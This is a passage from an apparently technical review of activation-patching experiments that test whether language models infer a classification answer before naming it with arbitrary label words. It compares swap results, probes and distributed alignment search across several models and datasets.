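| What the copied activation carries | Output with "cat"/"dog" | Flip? | Output in the baseline | Flip? |
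|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable answer | dog | No | false | No |
| An answer without a name | cat | Yes | true | Yes |
| The word "true" | true | No | true | Yes |

The last row shows why the baseline stays high in late layers, where the activation may just make the model output the source run's word. Copying that word counts as success in the baseline, because it is also the right name for the answer in the receiving prompt, but it counts as failure in the "cat"/"dog" experiment. A high baseline in late layers is therefore not evidence that the model still holds an unnamed answer there.

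Tao and colleagues treat the processing at a layer as shared if its flip rate is close to the baseline, and as different if it is far from it. This rule makes sense only where the baseline is high. In an early layer, both rates may be near zero, which shows only that the swap fails with any label words. Agreement is informative in a middle layer. If the baseline there is 80% and the "cat"/"dog" rate is 78%, changing the label words has barely lowered the flip rate, so most of the failures probably have another cause.

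A low flip rate is also ambiguous, since outputs of "dog" and "true" both count as failures. An unchanged answer means that the experimenter intervened too early or that the answer isn't transferable. A label word carried over from the other prompt suggests that she intervened too late. Tao and colleagues therefore report how often each kind of output occurs, as well as the flip rate.

### Why a probe is not enough

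Geiger and colleagues built a small network to show that a probe can succeed where a swap has no effect. The network receives three numbers, computes the sum of the first two and the sum of all three, and copies the third. The output depends only on the sum of all three.

A probe on the first quantity would recover $x + y$ perfectly, but the network does not use this quantity to compute its output. When we replace its value in a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6), the quantity changes from 3 to 9 and the output stays at 6. If the network computed its output by adding the third number to this quantity, the output would change to 12.

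Geiger and colleagues found a similar difference in BERT, an older language model, after training it on artificial entailment problems. They looked for the logical relation between the object phrases of the two sentences in each problem. Probes recovered this relation from nearly every location they examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

Swaps also avoid a limitation of probes. The experimenter chooses the probe's form, often a linear classifier, and the probe can miss information encoded in another form. A swap instead tests what the model's own later layers can use. But it gives less detail about which information they use, because it transfers everything in the activation at once.

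### Swapping part of an activation

The vector taken from the source run may hold the answer, the topic of the sentences, and traces of "true" and "false". To find out which of these matters, we want to swap only the part that represents the answer. We can't do this by picking individual numbers from the vector, because a network can spread one variable over many of them.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that computes "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates the vector $(p, q)$ by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. When only $q$ is true, the two numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. When both are true, they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying 0.60 into the run where only $q$ is true gives a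 sum of 1.54, so the output remains "false". It would have changed to "true" if the first number represented $p$. If we instead undo the rotation in both runs, copy the first coordinate across, and rotate back, the output does become "true". The network therefore represents $p$ separately, along a direction that combines both numbers.

In a large model, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it. With $h$ as the receiving activation and $h'$ as the source activation, the method puts in

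$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R h + P_1 R h'\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $P_0$ keeps all the others. The experimenter uses the hypothesised algorithm to work out what each swap should do, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the model's outputs match as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with one subspace for each variable and a further subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The experimenter still has to choose the size of the subspace by trial. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well.

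Tao and colleagues swap the whole vector, which corresponds to leaving out the $P_0$ term and keeping every coordinate of $h'$. Their method has no rotation to fit, so it can't succeed merely because a search found a convenient one. Distributed alignment search does fit a rotation, so it can succeed this way. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights that performed at chance. The search's success rate stayed at chance in small networks, but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A learned subspace therefore needs testing on pairs not used in the search, but the success rates in Geiger, Wu and colleagues' main tables come from the training pairs.

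A perfect score can also be misleading, because the subspace may not hold the variable being tested. Geiger and colleagues took a version of BERT trained on sentence pairs that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and looked for a variable that records whether one word entails the other. In layer 9, they found a 256-dimensional subspace for which every swap had the predicted effect. But this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with a success rate of 98%. It held the two words the model needed to judge the entailment, not the judgement itself. When they ran the same check on a network that compares pairs of objects, the representation of "these two are equal" did not split this way, and the success rate was at chance.

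## What happened when true/false activations were put into cat/dog prompts?

In Gemma-7B on MultiNLI, the typical output changed from "dog" to "cat" and then to "true" as the swap moved from early layers to late ones, the order the two-stage hypothesis predicts. Tao and colleagues also found middle layers where the swap worked on MultiNLI in three other models. The range of these layers was only three layers wide in Gemma-7B and 19 in the largest model.

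### Hypotheses, models and tasks

The experiment tests three hypotheses together: that a model infers an answer before naming it, that the inference doesn't depend on the label words, and that inferring and naming each happen in particular layers. The order of the outputs across layers is evidence about the first hypothesis, and the comparison with the baseline, in which both prompts use the default labels, is evidence about the second. If the third is also true, swaps should work in about the same layers with "cat"/"dog" as with "foo"/"bar".

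The four base models were Gemma-7B with 28 layers, Mistral-7B-v0.3 with 32, Gemma-2-27B with 46 and Llama-3.1-70B with 80. Three of the five datasets test entailment (MultiNLI, ANLI and RTE), one tests sentiment, and AG News tests classification into four news topics. Each dataset contributed about 300 test items. The entailment datasets used the seven label sets compared earlier.

Tao and colleagues averaged three runs of each setting. If that gives 900 independent swaps per layer, a flip rate of 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The actual uncertainty is larger, because all the swaps in a run depend on the same few demonstrations, and three runs cover only a few sets of demonstrations. A difference of two or three points between neighbouring layers is therefore too small to interpret, but a change from mostly "dog" to mostly "cat" is large enough.

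### Gemma-7B, layer by layer

As in the earlier example, the source run has "true"/"false" labels and outputs "true", and the receiving run would output "dog" if left alone.

| Layer of the swap | Share of the model's depth | Usual output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | up to 61% | dog |
| 18–20 | 64–71% | cat |
| 21–27 | 75–96% | increasingly "true" |

Swaps in the first 17 layers mostly fail, which may be because later layers add information from the receiving prompt to the residual stream. After a swap at layer 17, the vector at the last position comes entirely from the source run. But in layer 18, the attention heads at that position still attend to the earlier tokens of the receiving prompt, including the two sentences about the running children, and add what they copy to the vector. If that addition favours "not entailed" strongly enough, it outweighs the answer from the source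 run.

The model may therefore have already classified the sentences by layer 17, even though the swap fails at that layer. By about layer 18, enough of the answer has reached the last token for a swap there to change the output.

In layers 18 to 20, the flip rate was at least 70% in nearly all settings, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. After a swap at layer 20, the model has only eight layers left to get the word "cat" from the receiving prompt's demonstrations.

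The same three layers worked for nearly all the label sets, which supports the assumption that the boundary between inference and naming doesn't move much when the label words change.

From layer 21 on, the model increasingly outputs "true", although this word isn't a label in the receiving prompt. The change is gradual in the average over prompts, but it may not be gradual within a single prompt. The vector could become specific to one word slowly in every run, or abruptly at different layers in different runs, such as layer 21 in some and layer 25 in others. Both would produce much the same average.

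When true/false activations are put in at a few of the layers, the model outputs "cat" too often for guessing to explain. This is evidence against an entirely separate computation for each label set.

### How high could the flip rate be?

A flip rate of 70% leaves up to 30% of swaps unexplained, but some of these failures would occur even if the inference were fully shared. As calculated earlier, if Gemma-7B infers equally well with both label pairs on MultiNLI, it must pick the wrong word about 24% of the time with "cat"/"dog". If it makes these errors just as often after a swap, even a perfect transfer of the answer would produce the predicted word only about 76% of the time, which is below the 90% that Tao and colleagues treat as very strong evidence.

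Alternatively, Gemma-7B might name its answers correctly with "cat"/"dog" but infer them less well. An activation from a "true"/"false" run would then supply the better inference, and if the later layers could use it, the flip rate could approach 100%. The flip rate can therefore help separate two explanations that accuracy could not. A rate near 76% would point to naming errors and a rate near 100% to poorer inference, but "at least 70%" is compatible with both.

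This calculation assumes that naming errors are independent of the test item and equally likely for both words. If the model wrongly infers from the demonstrations that "dog" fits entailed pairs in one topic but not another, the ceiling could be higher or lower. Still, the estimate shows that a fixed threshold is harder for some models to reach than for others.

### What a probe can read in the same layers

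The pilot study with probes described earlier also used Gemma-7B, but on RTE. The next table shows its results alongside the swap results from layer 15 onward.

| Layers | "True"/"false" probe on other label words (RTE) | Swap into a "cat"/"dog" prompt (MultiNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 | accurate | output mostly stays "dog" |
| 18–20 | accurate | output mostly changes to "cat" |
| 21–28 | near chance | output increasingly "true" (last layer not swapped) |

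In both experiments, the common representation ends at layer 21. At that layer, a probe trained on the default labels stops working on other labels, and putting true/false activations into cat/dog prompts starts to make the model output "true". The exact match may be partly luck because the experiments use different datasets, but both concern entailment in the same model.

At layers 15 to 17, the probe can read the answer, but a swap doesn't change the output. The answer may be present at the last position but too weak to outweigh what later heads add from the receiving prompt's own sentences. Or it may be a by-product at that stage, with later layers relying on information that arrives afterwards. An experimenter could test these explanations by measuring the margin between "cat" and "dog" as well as the output word. If the copied answer is present but too weak, the swap should still raise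 the probability of "cat", even if "dog" remains more probable.

The probe's fall to chance also doesn't establish that the class direction has changed, because a misplaced threshold could produce the same result. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$ and predicts "entailed" if the score is positive. Suppose changing the label words adds the same vector $d$ to every activation. Every score then changes by $w \cdot d$, and if this change is large enough, all the scores end up on the same side of zero. With balanced classes, accuracy is then 50%, even though the classes are as far apart as before.

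The swaps don't depend on a decision boundary that a probe learned from other runs. In the late layers, they make the model output a label word from the source prompt, which suggests that the activation has become specific to the words in that prompt.

### The same window in larger models

The next table shows the layers in which swaps from "true"/"false" into "cat"/"dog" were effective on MultiNLI. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The last column repeats the calculation for Gemma-7B, and gives the expected flip rate for a perfect transfer if naming errors caused all the accuracy lost with "cat"/"dog".

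| Model | Effective layers | Depth | Width | Layers left afterwards | Flip rate from a perfect transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 18–20 of 28 | 64–71% | 3 layers (11%) | 8 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 15–19 of 32 | 47–59% | 5 layers (16%) | 13 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 24–29 of 46 | 52–63% | 6 layers (13%) | 17 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34–52 of 80 | 43–65% | 19 layers (24%) | 28 | 99% |

All four windows lie around the middle of the model or somewhat later, but no single depth falls in all of them. Mistral-7B's window ends at 59% of the depth and Gemma-7B's begins at 64%, although the models are similar in size. A swap tried only at 55% would show the effect in three of the models and miss it in Gemma-7B. This is a good reason to repeat the swap at every layer instead of reusing a layer number from another model.

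Llama-3.1-70B has by far the widest window, both in layers and as a share of its depth. The last token's activation can supply an answer from layer 34, and for 18 more layers the answer's link to "true" or "false" is weak enough that it can still be renamed. Another 28 layers remain after layer 52. So this model doesn't have to name an answer as soon as it is available.

The 7B models' trouble with the words "cat" and "dog" may partly explain why their windows are narrow. If perfect transfer gives a rate of 76%, a small loss at a neighbouring layer is enough to push it below 70%, whereas Llama-3.1-70B can lose almost 30 points first. But Gemma-2-27B can lose almost as many points as Llama-3.1-70B, and its window is only six layers wide, a smaller share of its depth than in Mistral-7B. The four models differ in family, size and number of layers, so we can't say which of these sets the width.

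### Four classes, hard datasets and empty cells

On AG News, the windows were narrower. A random choice among four labels would give a flip rate of only 25%, so guessing can't explain a high rate here any better than in the two-class tasks. But a model has to learn four names from the demonstrations instead of two, and a swap can fail by producing any of three wrong labels or a word from neither label space (the next section covers this last case).

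The accuracies show how much of a problem the names alone could be. Gemma-7B scored 81.0% on AG News with the letters "a" to "d" and 57.2% with "foo", "bar", "baz" and "qux". Suppose that the model makes no naming errors with the letters, and that its errors with the four words are spread evenly over the wrong labels. If $p = 0.81$ is its accuracy at inferring the topic and $s$ its naming error rate with the words, then

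$$0.572 = p(1-s) + (1-p)\frac{s}{3}$$

which gives an $s$ of about 32%. A perfect transfer of the topic would then lead to the right word in only 68% of swaps. Gemma-7B could therefore miss the 70% mark at every layer even if its inference were exactly the same for both label sets. The same arithmetic for two classes gives a ceiling of about 70% for Gemma-2-27B on ANLI with "cat"/"dog", where its accuracy had fallen to 64.3%.

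Tao and colleagues list no effective layers for some combinations of model, dataset and label words. They explain that accuracy was too low to make the intervention worthwhile. This is sensible in principle, because if a model can't work out what "cat" stands for, its output after a swap is weak evidence of whether the inference was shared.

However, low accuracy doesn't fully account for the missing entries. The appendix discusses intervention results for "foo"/"bar" on RTE, but the summary of layers lists that setting as not run. The entry for Gemma-2-27B on AG News is also missing, even though its accuracy there is 76.9%, higher than Gemma-7B's on MultiNLI with "cat"/"dog". An empty cell may therefore mean either that nobody tried the swap or that the swap worked in no layer. Only a failed swap in a setting with good accuracy would count against the hypothesis.

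Tao and colleagues chose prompts that gave good accuracy, so their positive results support shared inference only when a model performs reasonably well with the new label words.

### Later work on newer models

Tao and colleagues published the experiment in November 2024, in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. All four models date from that year. A brief search found no replications of the cross-label swap and no failed attempts at one. The closest later work uses other interventions, but it gives some idea of where the window might be in newer models.

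Gao and Gao measured when the class of the query reaches the last position in Qwen3-4B. They kept the label words fixed, replaced the query's sentence with one of the opposite class, and copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token from the changed run into the original one. Changing the sentence moved the margin by 1.33 nats in total. The heads in layers 21 to 29 carried 1.10 nats of this, and just two heads, in layers 22 and 23, carried 0.53. (Gao and Gao count layers from zero, so these two heads are in the 23rd and 24th of 36 layers, at 64% and 67% of the depth.)

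Most of the direct contribution to the label's score came later, from heads in the last six layers. Qwen3-4B therefore has roughly the sequence that the swaps suggest for Gemma-7B, in which the query's class arrives at about two thirds of the depth and the label word comes later. However, the heads that fetch labels from the demonstrations are in layers 21 to 29, so some of them come before the two heads that supply much of the query's class.

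Llama-3.2-3B has an even less distinct boundary. When Gao and Gao copied head outputs at its last token in three bands of layers, the effect was 0.03 nats for layers 0 to 9, 0.18 for layers 10 to 17 and 0.13 for layers 18 to 27. The heads that fetch labels start at layer 14 and continue to the last layer. If both processes are spread out, a cross-label swap might not reveal any layer at which the inference is complete but the naming has not begun. The 19-layer window in Llama-3.1-70B would then not help predict the result in a small model from a related family. Nobody seems to have tried the swap on Llama-3.2-3B, though it would take fairly little compute.

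Gao and Gao also report a mistake in one of their own controls. To test whether a chosen set of heads was sufficient, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the last position with reference values. In the first version, some of these values came from the same prompts written with a different pair of label words. This mismatch changed the results by up to a nat in either direction, while the model's normal margins in that test were only 0.55 and 1.13 nats. So activations from prompts that differ only in their label words are not interchangeable at every point in the model.

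This doesn't contradict the swap results, because the control replaced the outputs of about a thousand heads throughout the model, including late layers where we expect activations to be specific to a word. But it means we can't generalise from a successful swap at layer 18 to the whole network.

Liu describes a similar sequence in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts in which every demonstration has the same wrong label. Liu used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. At layers 9 to 11, the correct label ranked above the wrong one on nearly 100% of items. By layer 14, this had fallen to 0%. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and that later layers then override it with the label from the demonstrations.

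The late change fits a model that selects its output word after the middle layers, but the near-perfect score in those middle layers is hard to interpret. Every test item described a dog and counted as correct if "dog" had a higher probability than "cat", so a lens that gave "dog" a higher probability at those layers whatever the input would also score 100%. Prompts with balanced labels gave the same near-perfect score at layers 9 to 11, which is what such a bias would produce. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt controls for bias in the lens. The comparison shows that the uniform labels cause the collapse in the later layers, but to show that the middle layers contain a correct answer, the lens would also have to rank "cat" first for descriptions of cats.

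## Is the swapped activation an answer, and is it free of the usual label words?

The middle-layer activation copied from a "true"/"false" run probably holds an answer, although the evidence is much better in Llama-3.1-70B than in Gemma-7B. We know less about what a "cat"/"dog" run produces by itself, because Tao and colleagues copied activations in only one direction.

### The activation might carry only the sentences

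The source run's activation might contain a good summary of the two sentences about the chef and the onion, but no verdict on whether the first entails the second. After the swap, the later layers could compute the verdict from this summary and the "cat"/"dog" demonstrations, and output "cat". The flip rate would then be high even though the source run had not computed the verdict by that layer. Tao and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and accept that the label swaps alone show only that the later layers at least choose the label word.

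Their control changes the task but keeps the label words "true" and "false" in both runs. In the receiving run, the model still judges entailment. In the source run, it does one of four other tasks on sentence pairs from the same dataset, MultiNLI. Two of the tasks are to identify where the sentences came from (government documents or fiction in one, government documents or telephone recordings in the other). The third is to decide whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, and the fourth is to decide whether the second sentence contains a negation.

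The demonstrations contain the same sentences for every task, and only their labels differ. Without instructions, the models did not learn the new tasks well enough, so Tao and colleagues put an explicit instruction before each example.

A source pair could come from a government document and have a first sentence that does not entail the second. The source run outputs "true", meaning "government". Without the swap, the receiving run would output "false" for its own pair. Its output after the swap depends on what the later layers do with the copied activation.

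| What the later layers do | Output for this pair | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the copied activation | false | 0% |
| Judge entailment from the copied sentences | false | about 50% |
| Use the source run's answer | true | close to 100% |

The 50% figure depends on the answer to the source task being unrelated to entailment. This is reasonable for the two tasks about origin but doubtful for the other two, because Tao and colleagues chose those to reflect shortcuts that a model may use on entailment data. A pair whose words all overlap is more likely to look entailed, and the instruction for the negation task assigns the positive label to pairs without negation. If the answers to the source task and to entailment agree on 70% of pairs, judging entailment from the copied sentences would be enough to give a flip rate of about 70%. The tasks about origin are therefore the better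 controls.

The next table gives the source run's accuracy on each task, followed by the layers in which the flip rate first levelled off.

| Source task | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction | 60.6% (18–20) | 86.4% (16–18) | 74.4% (24–28) | 84.1% (40–52) |
| Government or telephone | 71.3% (18–20) | 95.1% (16–18) | 93.6% (24–28) | 98.7% (41–52) |
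| Negation | 59.0% (18–20) | 59.1% (16–18) | 75.2% (24–26) | 78.2% (34–52) |
| Word overlap | 58.4% (18–20) | 77.6% (16–18) | 68.6% (24–28) | 81.1% (34–52) |

Tao and colleagues report that the flip rate rose significantly above 50% in every setting except one in Mistral-7B. The layers where it rose are mostly the ones where the "cat"/"dog" swaps worked. This is evidence that the activation carries more than the sentences, because nothing in the receiving prompt would lead the later layers to sort sentences by origin.

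The evidence is weak for Gemma-7B, however, because its source runs were not good at their tasks. Suppose that a model does the assigned task perfectly on a fraction $a$ of the pairs, and that its answers on the others are right half the time. Its accuracy is then

$$a + \frac{1-a}{2}$$

An accuracy of 58.4% gives $a$ ≈ 17%. On the other 83% of pairs, the source run could have been judging entailment despite its instructions. If so, its output would match the answer the receiving run computed from the sentences, and the swap would succeed even if the activation held no answer. The same calculation gives 90% for Mistral-7B and 97% for Llama-3.1-70B on the task with telephone recordings, so this explanation can't account for much of the swap's success there.

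The flip rates also differed between tasks in height and in where they peaked. Tao and colleagues reply that changing the task probably changes the circuits the model uses, so the activations would transfer less well. They consider it enough that the early layers do some of the inference. That is a fair reading, but it means we can't use the control to measure how much of the flip rate in the "cat"/"dog" experiment comes from a finished answer.

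In Llama-3.1-70B, the "cat"/"dog" swaps work from layer 34, but the flip rates for the two tasks about origin don't level off until layers 40 and 41. The model may need more layers to compute where a text comes from. Another possibility is that the activation in layers 34 to 39 holds mostly the sentences, and later layers finish the entailment task. The case for a transferred answer is strongest from layer 41 to 52, where both experiments work.

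As in the default-label baseline, we learn little from success in the last layers, because both runs use the same label words. Tao and colleagues require only that the flip rate in the control exceed 50% before the rate in the "cat"/"dog" experiment falls to zero. This criterion is lenient because the activation is already becoming specific to a word while the "cat"/"dog" rate is falling. The informative layers are those where a "cat"/"dog" swap still produces "cat".

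Even in those layers, the activation might carry the sentences and the task, such as "sort by origin", and the later layers might do the sorting. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It tested a model on patterns in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Given only two items and no demonstrations, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8% of the time. Copying the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads into these runs from runs with ten demonstrations raised the figures to 56% and 73%.

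Copying only the nine heads that retrieve the answer gave 18% for ABA, which the paper takes as evidence that these heads do not simply insert an answer. But the two prompts ended with the same items, so the copied outputs could still have contained some of the answer. A source prompt ending with different items would better separate the rule from the answer. The experiment still makes it plausible that activations at the last position can carry a rule that later layers apply, and the changed-task control doesn't rule this out.

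### Accepting an answer is not producing one

A successful swap shows that the later layers can use the answer from a "true"/"false" run after a "cat"/"dog" prompt. Invariance also requires the "cat"/"dog" run itself to produce an equivalent answer.

The swap can work even if the two runs compute the answer differently, because the later layers have the same weights in both. Those layers already process the "true"/"false" run's representation of "entailed" when a prompt uses the default labels, so they may also be able to use it after a "cat"/"dog" prompt. For example, a normal "cat"/"dog" run might compare the query with each demonstration and never represent "entailed" at the last position. The copied activation would then supply a representation that the run doesn't ordinarily form.

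The probe described earlier partly fills this gap because it could decode the class from runs with other label words, but it doesn't show that the later layers use this information.

In Qwen3-4B runs with invented labels, Gao and Gao repeated the swap of the two heads that supply much of the query's class, but kept the attention queries of layers 24 to 35 at their original values. (An attention query is the vector a head uses to decide which positions to read from.) The effect fell from 0.53 nats to 0.04. A run with invented labels therefore produces a representation of the class and uses it to direct later attention. This experiment does not compare that representation with the one in a default-label run.

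One way to make the comparison would be to adapt a method from Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. They define a feature as invariant if it barely changes when a text is paraphrased but does change when its meaning changes. To find such features, they look for directions $v$ with a large value of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{meaning}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\text{paraphrase}}\, v}$$

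where each $S$ summarises how activations vary under one kind of change. For label words, we could replace paraphrasing with label remapping, and changes of meaning with changes in the query's class. A large $\lambda$ would identify a direction that depends on the answer and hardly at all on its name. This would still be a measurement of similarity, so an experimenter would need to swap that direction between runs to find out whether the model uses it.

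More swaps of whole activations would also help.

| Source run | Receiving run | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| true/false | cat/dog | Later layers can use a default run's answer after a remapped prompt |
| cat/dog | true/false | A remapped run produces an answer that later layers can use after a default prompt |
| cat/dog | foo/bar | Two remapped runs share a format, whether or not a default run uses it too |

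Tao and colleagues did only the swap in the first row, and they state that they did not try the reverse. In a brief search, I found no experiment designed to do either of the other kinds of swap.

If swapping activations from "cat"/"dog" into "true"/"false" also worked, it would be hard to argue that the remapped run has a separate format. If swaps worked only in the original direction, the later layers would seem to accept an answer that the remapped run doesn't itself produce. If swaps worked between "cat"/"dog" and "foo"/"bar" but not from "cat"/"dog" into "true"/"false", that would suggest one format for arbitrary labels and another for the default ones.

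In the reverse swap, naming errors would occur in the source run instead. If Gemma-7B infers "not entailed" but outputs "cat" by mistake, a perfect transfer produces "false", and the experimenter counts a failure because she expected "true". The 24% naming error rate estimated earlier for MultiNLI would limit the flip rate to about 76%, as in the original direction. Llama-3.1-70B would be a better model to test because its estimated naming error rate is about 1%.

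Gao and Gao accidentally ran something close to a swap between two remapped prompts in the faulty control described earlier. When the replacement values came from the same sentences under a different pair of invented labels, the margin in Qwen3-4B was 0.49 nats above normal. When the values came from another prompt with the same label pair, the margin was 0.28 nats below normal.

The result suggests that some activations from one invented-label run can help in another. But the corrected version changed the sentences as well as the label pair, and the new prompt had the opposite answer about half the time. The improvement under the faulty version may have come from the matching answer, so we can't use it to measure how well activations transfer between label spaces.

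### An answer in the usual words, translated afterwards

When the prompt's labels are "cat" and "dog", a model might still compute "true" first and then translate it into "cat". The middle layers would then share a representation across label spaces, but that representation would encode a default label word, or something very close to one.

This would be consistent with the invariance equation, because if the inference function always returns "true" for entailed pairs, its result is the same under every remapping. But it would change our understanding of the shared result, since the usual label words would have a role in the computation even when the prompt never mentions them.

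Some evidence comes from AG News, whose default labels are "world", "sports", "business" and "sci/tech". Tao and colleagues found that after some swaps into remapped prompts, the model output "science" or "technology" for articles that belong under "sci/tech", and "politics" for articles like those labelled "world". They conclude that the later layers had decoded the right answer, but that naming it was more easily disrupted with four classes than with two.

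These words are hard to explain if the activation held only the default label as a token. Gemma-7B splits "sci/tech" into pieces starting with "sci", so "science" is not the first token of the default label. The activation seems to have held a meaning that several words could express.

"Politics" fits less well with the claim that the activation held a finished answer. It is narrower than "world", which also covers disasters and wars. If the activation recorded only which of the four classes the article belonged to, we wouldn't expect it to lead to the more specific word. It may have kept some of the article's content, in which case the output reflects both the article's subject and the source run's classification.

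Another clue comes from AG News, where one of the remapped label sets consisted of near-synonyms of the default labels. The next table lists the layers in which swaps from the default labels worked.

| New label words | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| international, athletics, commerce, innovation | 18–21 | 17–19 | 25–34 | 35–48 |
| a, b, c, d | 18–19 | 16–18 | 25 | 35–47 |
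| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18–19 | 17–18 | 25 | 35–47 |

In Gemma-2-27B, swaps worked in ten layers with near-synonyms but in only one with letters or digits. Differences in accuracy can't explain this, because the model scored 84.1% with the near-synonyms, 83.4% with the letters and 83.0% with the digits. From layer 26 to 34, an activation from the default run could still lead to "athletics", but apparently no longer to "b". By then, the activation must have been closer in meaning to "sports" than a neutral marker for the second class would be. An activation that favours "sports" may also favour "athletics", so the swap could work with almost no renaming.

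All three label sets worked at layer 25, so there may be a short stage when the answer is easy to rename, then a longer one when it is tied to a meaning but not yet to a single word. But the difference was much smaller in the other three models, and only one layer in Llama-3.1-70B.

These results don't establish that a remapped run goes through the default words without a swap. In every swap, the source prompt contained the default labels, so we would expect its activations to favor them. To test for translation, an experimenter would have to examine a "cat"/"dog" run with no swap. She could apply the logit lens to the middle layers and check whether "true" ranks above "false" when the model is about to output "cat", and below it when the model is about to output "dog". She could then remove the direction that separates "true" from "false" and check whether the model still outputs the right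 label.

Other evidence on whether models reason in an intermediate vocabulary is mixed. Liu's lens results, described earlier, would suggest that they do if we could rule out a constant preference for "dog". Gao and Gao's lookup account does not require a default word, but they did not test whether a default word also becomes more probable during the computation.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, discuss work by Gurnee and colleagues on representations that a model can readily put into words. Those representations supported flexible inference, but the model could parse text and make routine inferences without them. Judging entailment under unfamiliar labels might require these representations, or it might be routine enough to do without them. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose checking whether their logic task uses such representations but have not done so.

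### Did the choice of settings produce the result?

Tao and colleagues aimed for 70% accuracy. They started with 16 demonstrations in a bare layout, then tried 32, and finally changed the layout or added a hint such as "Topic:". A sceptic could object that they kept adjusting the prompt until they had cases that suited their hypothesis.

They answer that they chose settings by accuracy, not by the outcome of the swaps, and that they tested a wide range of label words. They also ran some swaps in settings with poor accuracy, around 60% for two classes or 40% for four, and report that the flip rates generally followed the same trend across layers, but more weakly. They mention one exception among the more accurate settings, Mistral-7B on AG News.

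They still found effective layers in several settings below the 70% line. Mistral-7B was only 61.6% accurate on MultiNLI with "foo"/"bar", and the swaps worked in layers 15 to 17. Gemma-7B was 62.0% accurate on RTE with "black"/"white", and the swaps worked in layers 18 to 20. In both cases, the effective layers are close to those in more accurate settings. We would expect weaker results in these settings even if the inference were fully shared. By the earlier arithmetic, naming errors alone would limit Gemma-7B's flip rate on RTE to about 69%.

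Selecting settings by accuracy avoids choosing them for their flip rates, but it causes a different problem. A model that uses a separate and worse computation for "cat" and "dog" would also be inaccurate with those labels. Tao and colleagues argue that failed swaps in inaccurate settings would not weaken their case, because the model probably never developed the necessary abstractions. Under this rule, the settings most likely to contain a separate computation can't count against the hypothesis. Gemma-7B on ANLI with "cat"/"dog" is an example. The swaps can therefore show that sharing occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often.

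### How much of the vector does the answer need?

Swapping the whole activation can't show whether the effect comes from the answer or from something else the activation holds, such as information about the input sentences. If copying only one or two directions had the same effect, the copy would have far less room for that information.

Kean and Boix-Adsera found that a model's judgement of logical validity can depend on a subspace this small. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B arguments such as "If the lamp is old, then it is green. The lamp is green. Therefore, the lamp is old", which is invalid. The models had to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced every token's activation $h$ by

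$$\mu + UU^\top(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over unrelated text, and $U$ contains the directions to keep. They adjusted $U$ until the model's answers stayed as close as possible to its normal ones, then repeated the search with fewer directions.

Two directions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The next table gives accuracy on validity, averaged over both models. The researchers fitted the directions without the nonsense words or the new phrasings of the rule.

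| Test arguments | Unchanged model | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| New phrasing | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Nonsense words | 97% | 96% | 51% |

Removing the subspace hardly affected performance on factual questions, word recall or multiplication, while keeping only the subspace reduced performance on the control tasks to chance or below. Multi-step deduction was an exception, since both changes affected it. The selected layers, at about 61% and 44% of the models' depth, are within the range where Tao and colleagues' swaps worked. The answer to a task resembling entailment can thus occupy a very small part of an activation.

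The study provides less evidence on whether that answer is independent of its label. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether the subspace just controls the choice between "1" and "2" by asking the same factual questions, from MMLU, with the labels 1/2 and A/B. With the subspace intact, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the formats. In the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B, removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with 1/2 but had no effect with A/B, so by that layer the subspace had become specific to the output labels. In Gemma-4-12B, the contrast was smaller, and accuracy fell in both formats.

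Removing the subspace in the middle layers left the factual questions largely unaffected, so it is evidently not a general switch between "1" and "2". But the logic task always used 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so the subspace could represent either validity or "valid, so answer 1". Varying the labels on factual questions doesn't distinguish between these.

The design is another reason to suspect that the label matters. Tao and colleagues leave the earlier positions intact, so the later layers can retrieve the new label words from them. Kean and Boix-Adsera apply their projection at every position, which leaves the later layers of Gemma-4-12B with one number per token. Those layers probably cannot recover the instruction that "1" means valid, although the pattern of numbers across the instruction might preserve some of it. The search may therefore have selected directions that produce "1"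 or "2" with little dependence on the prompt.

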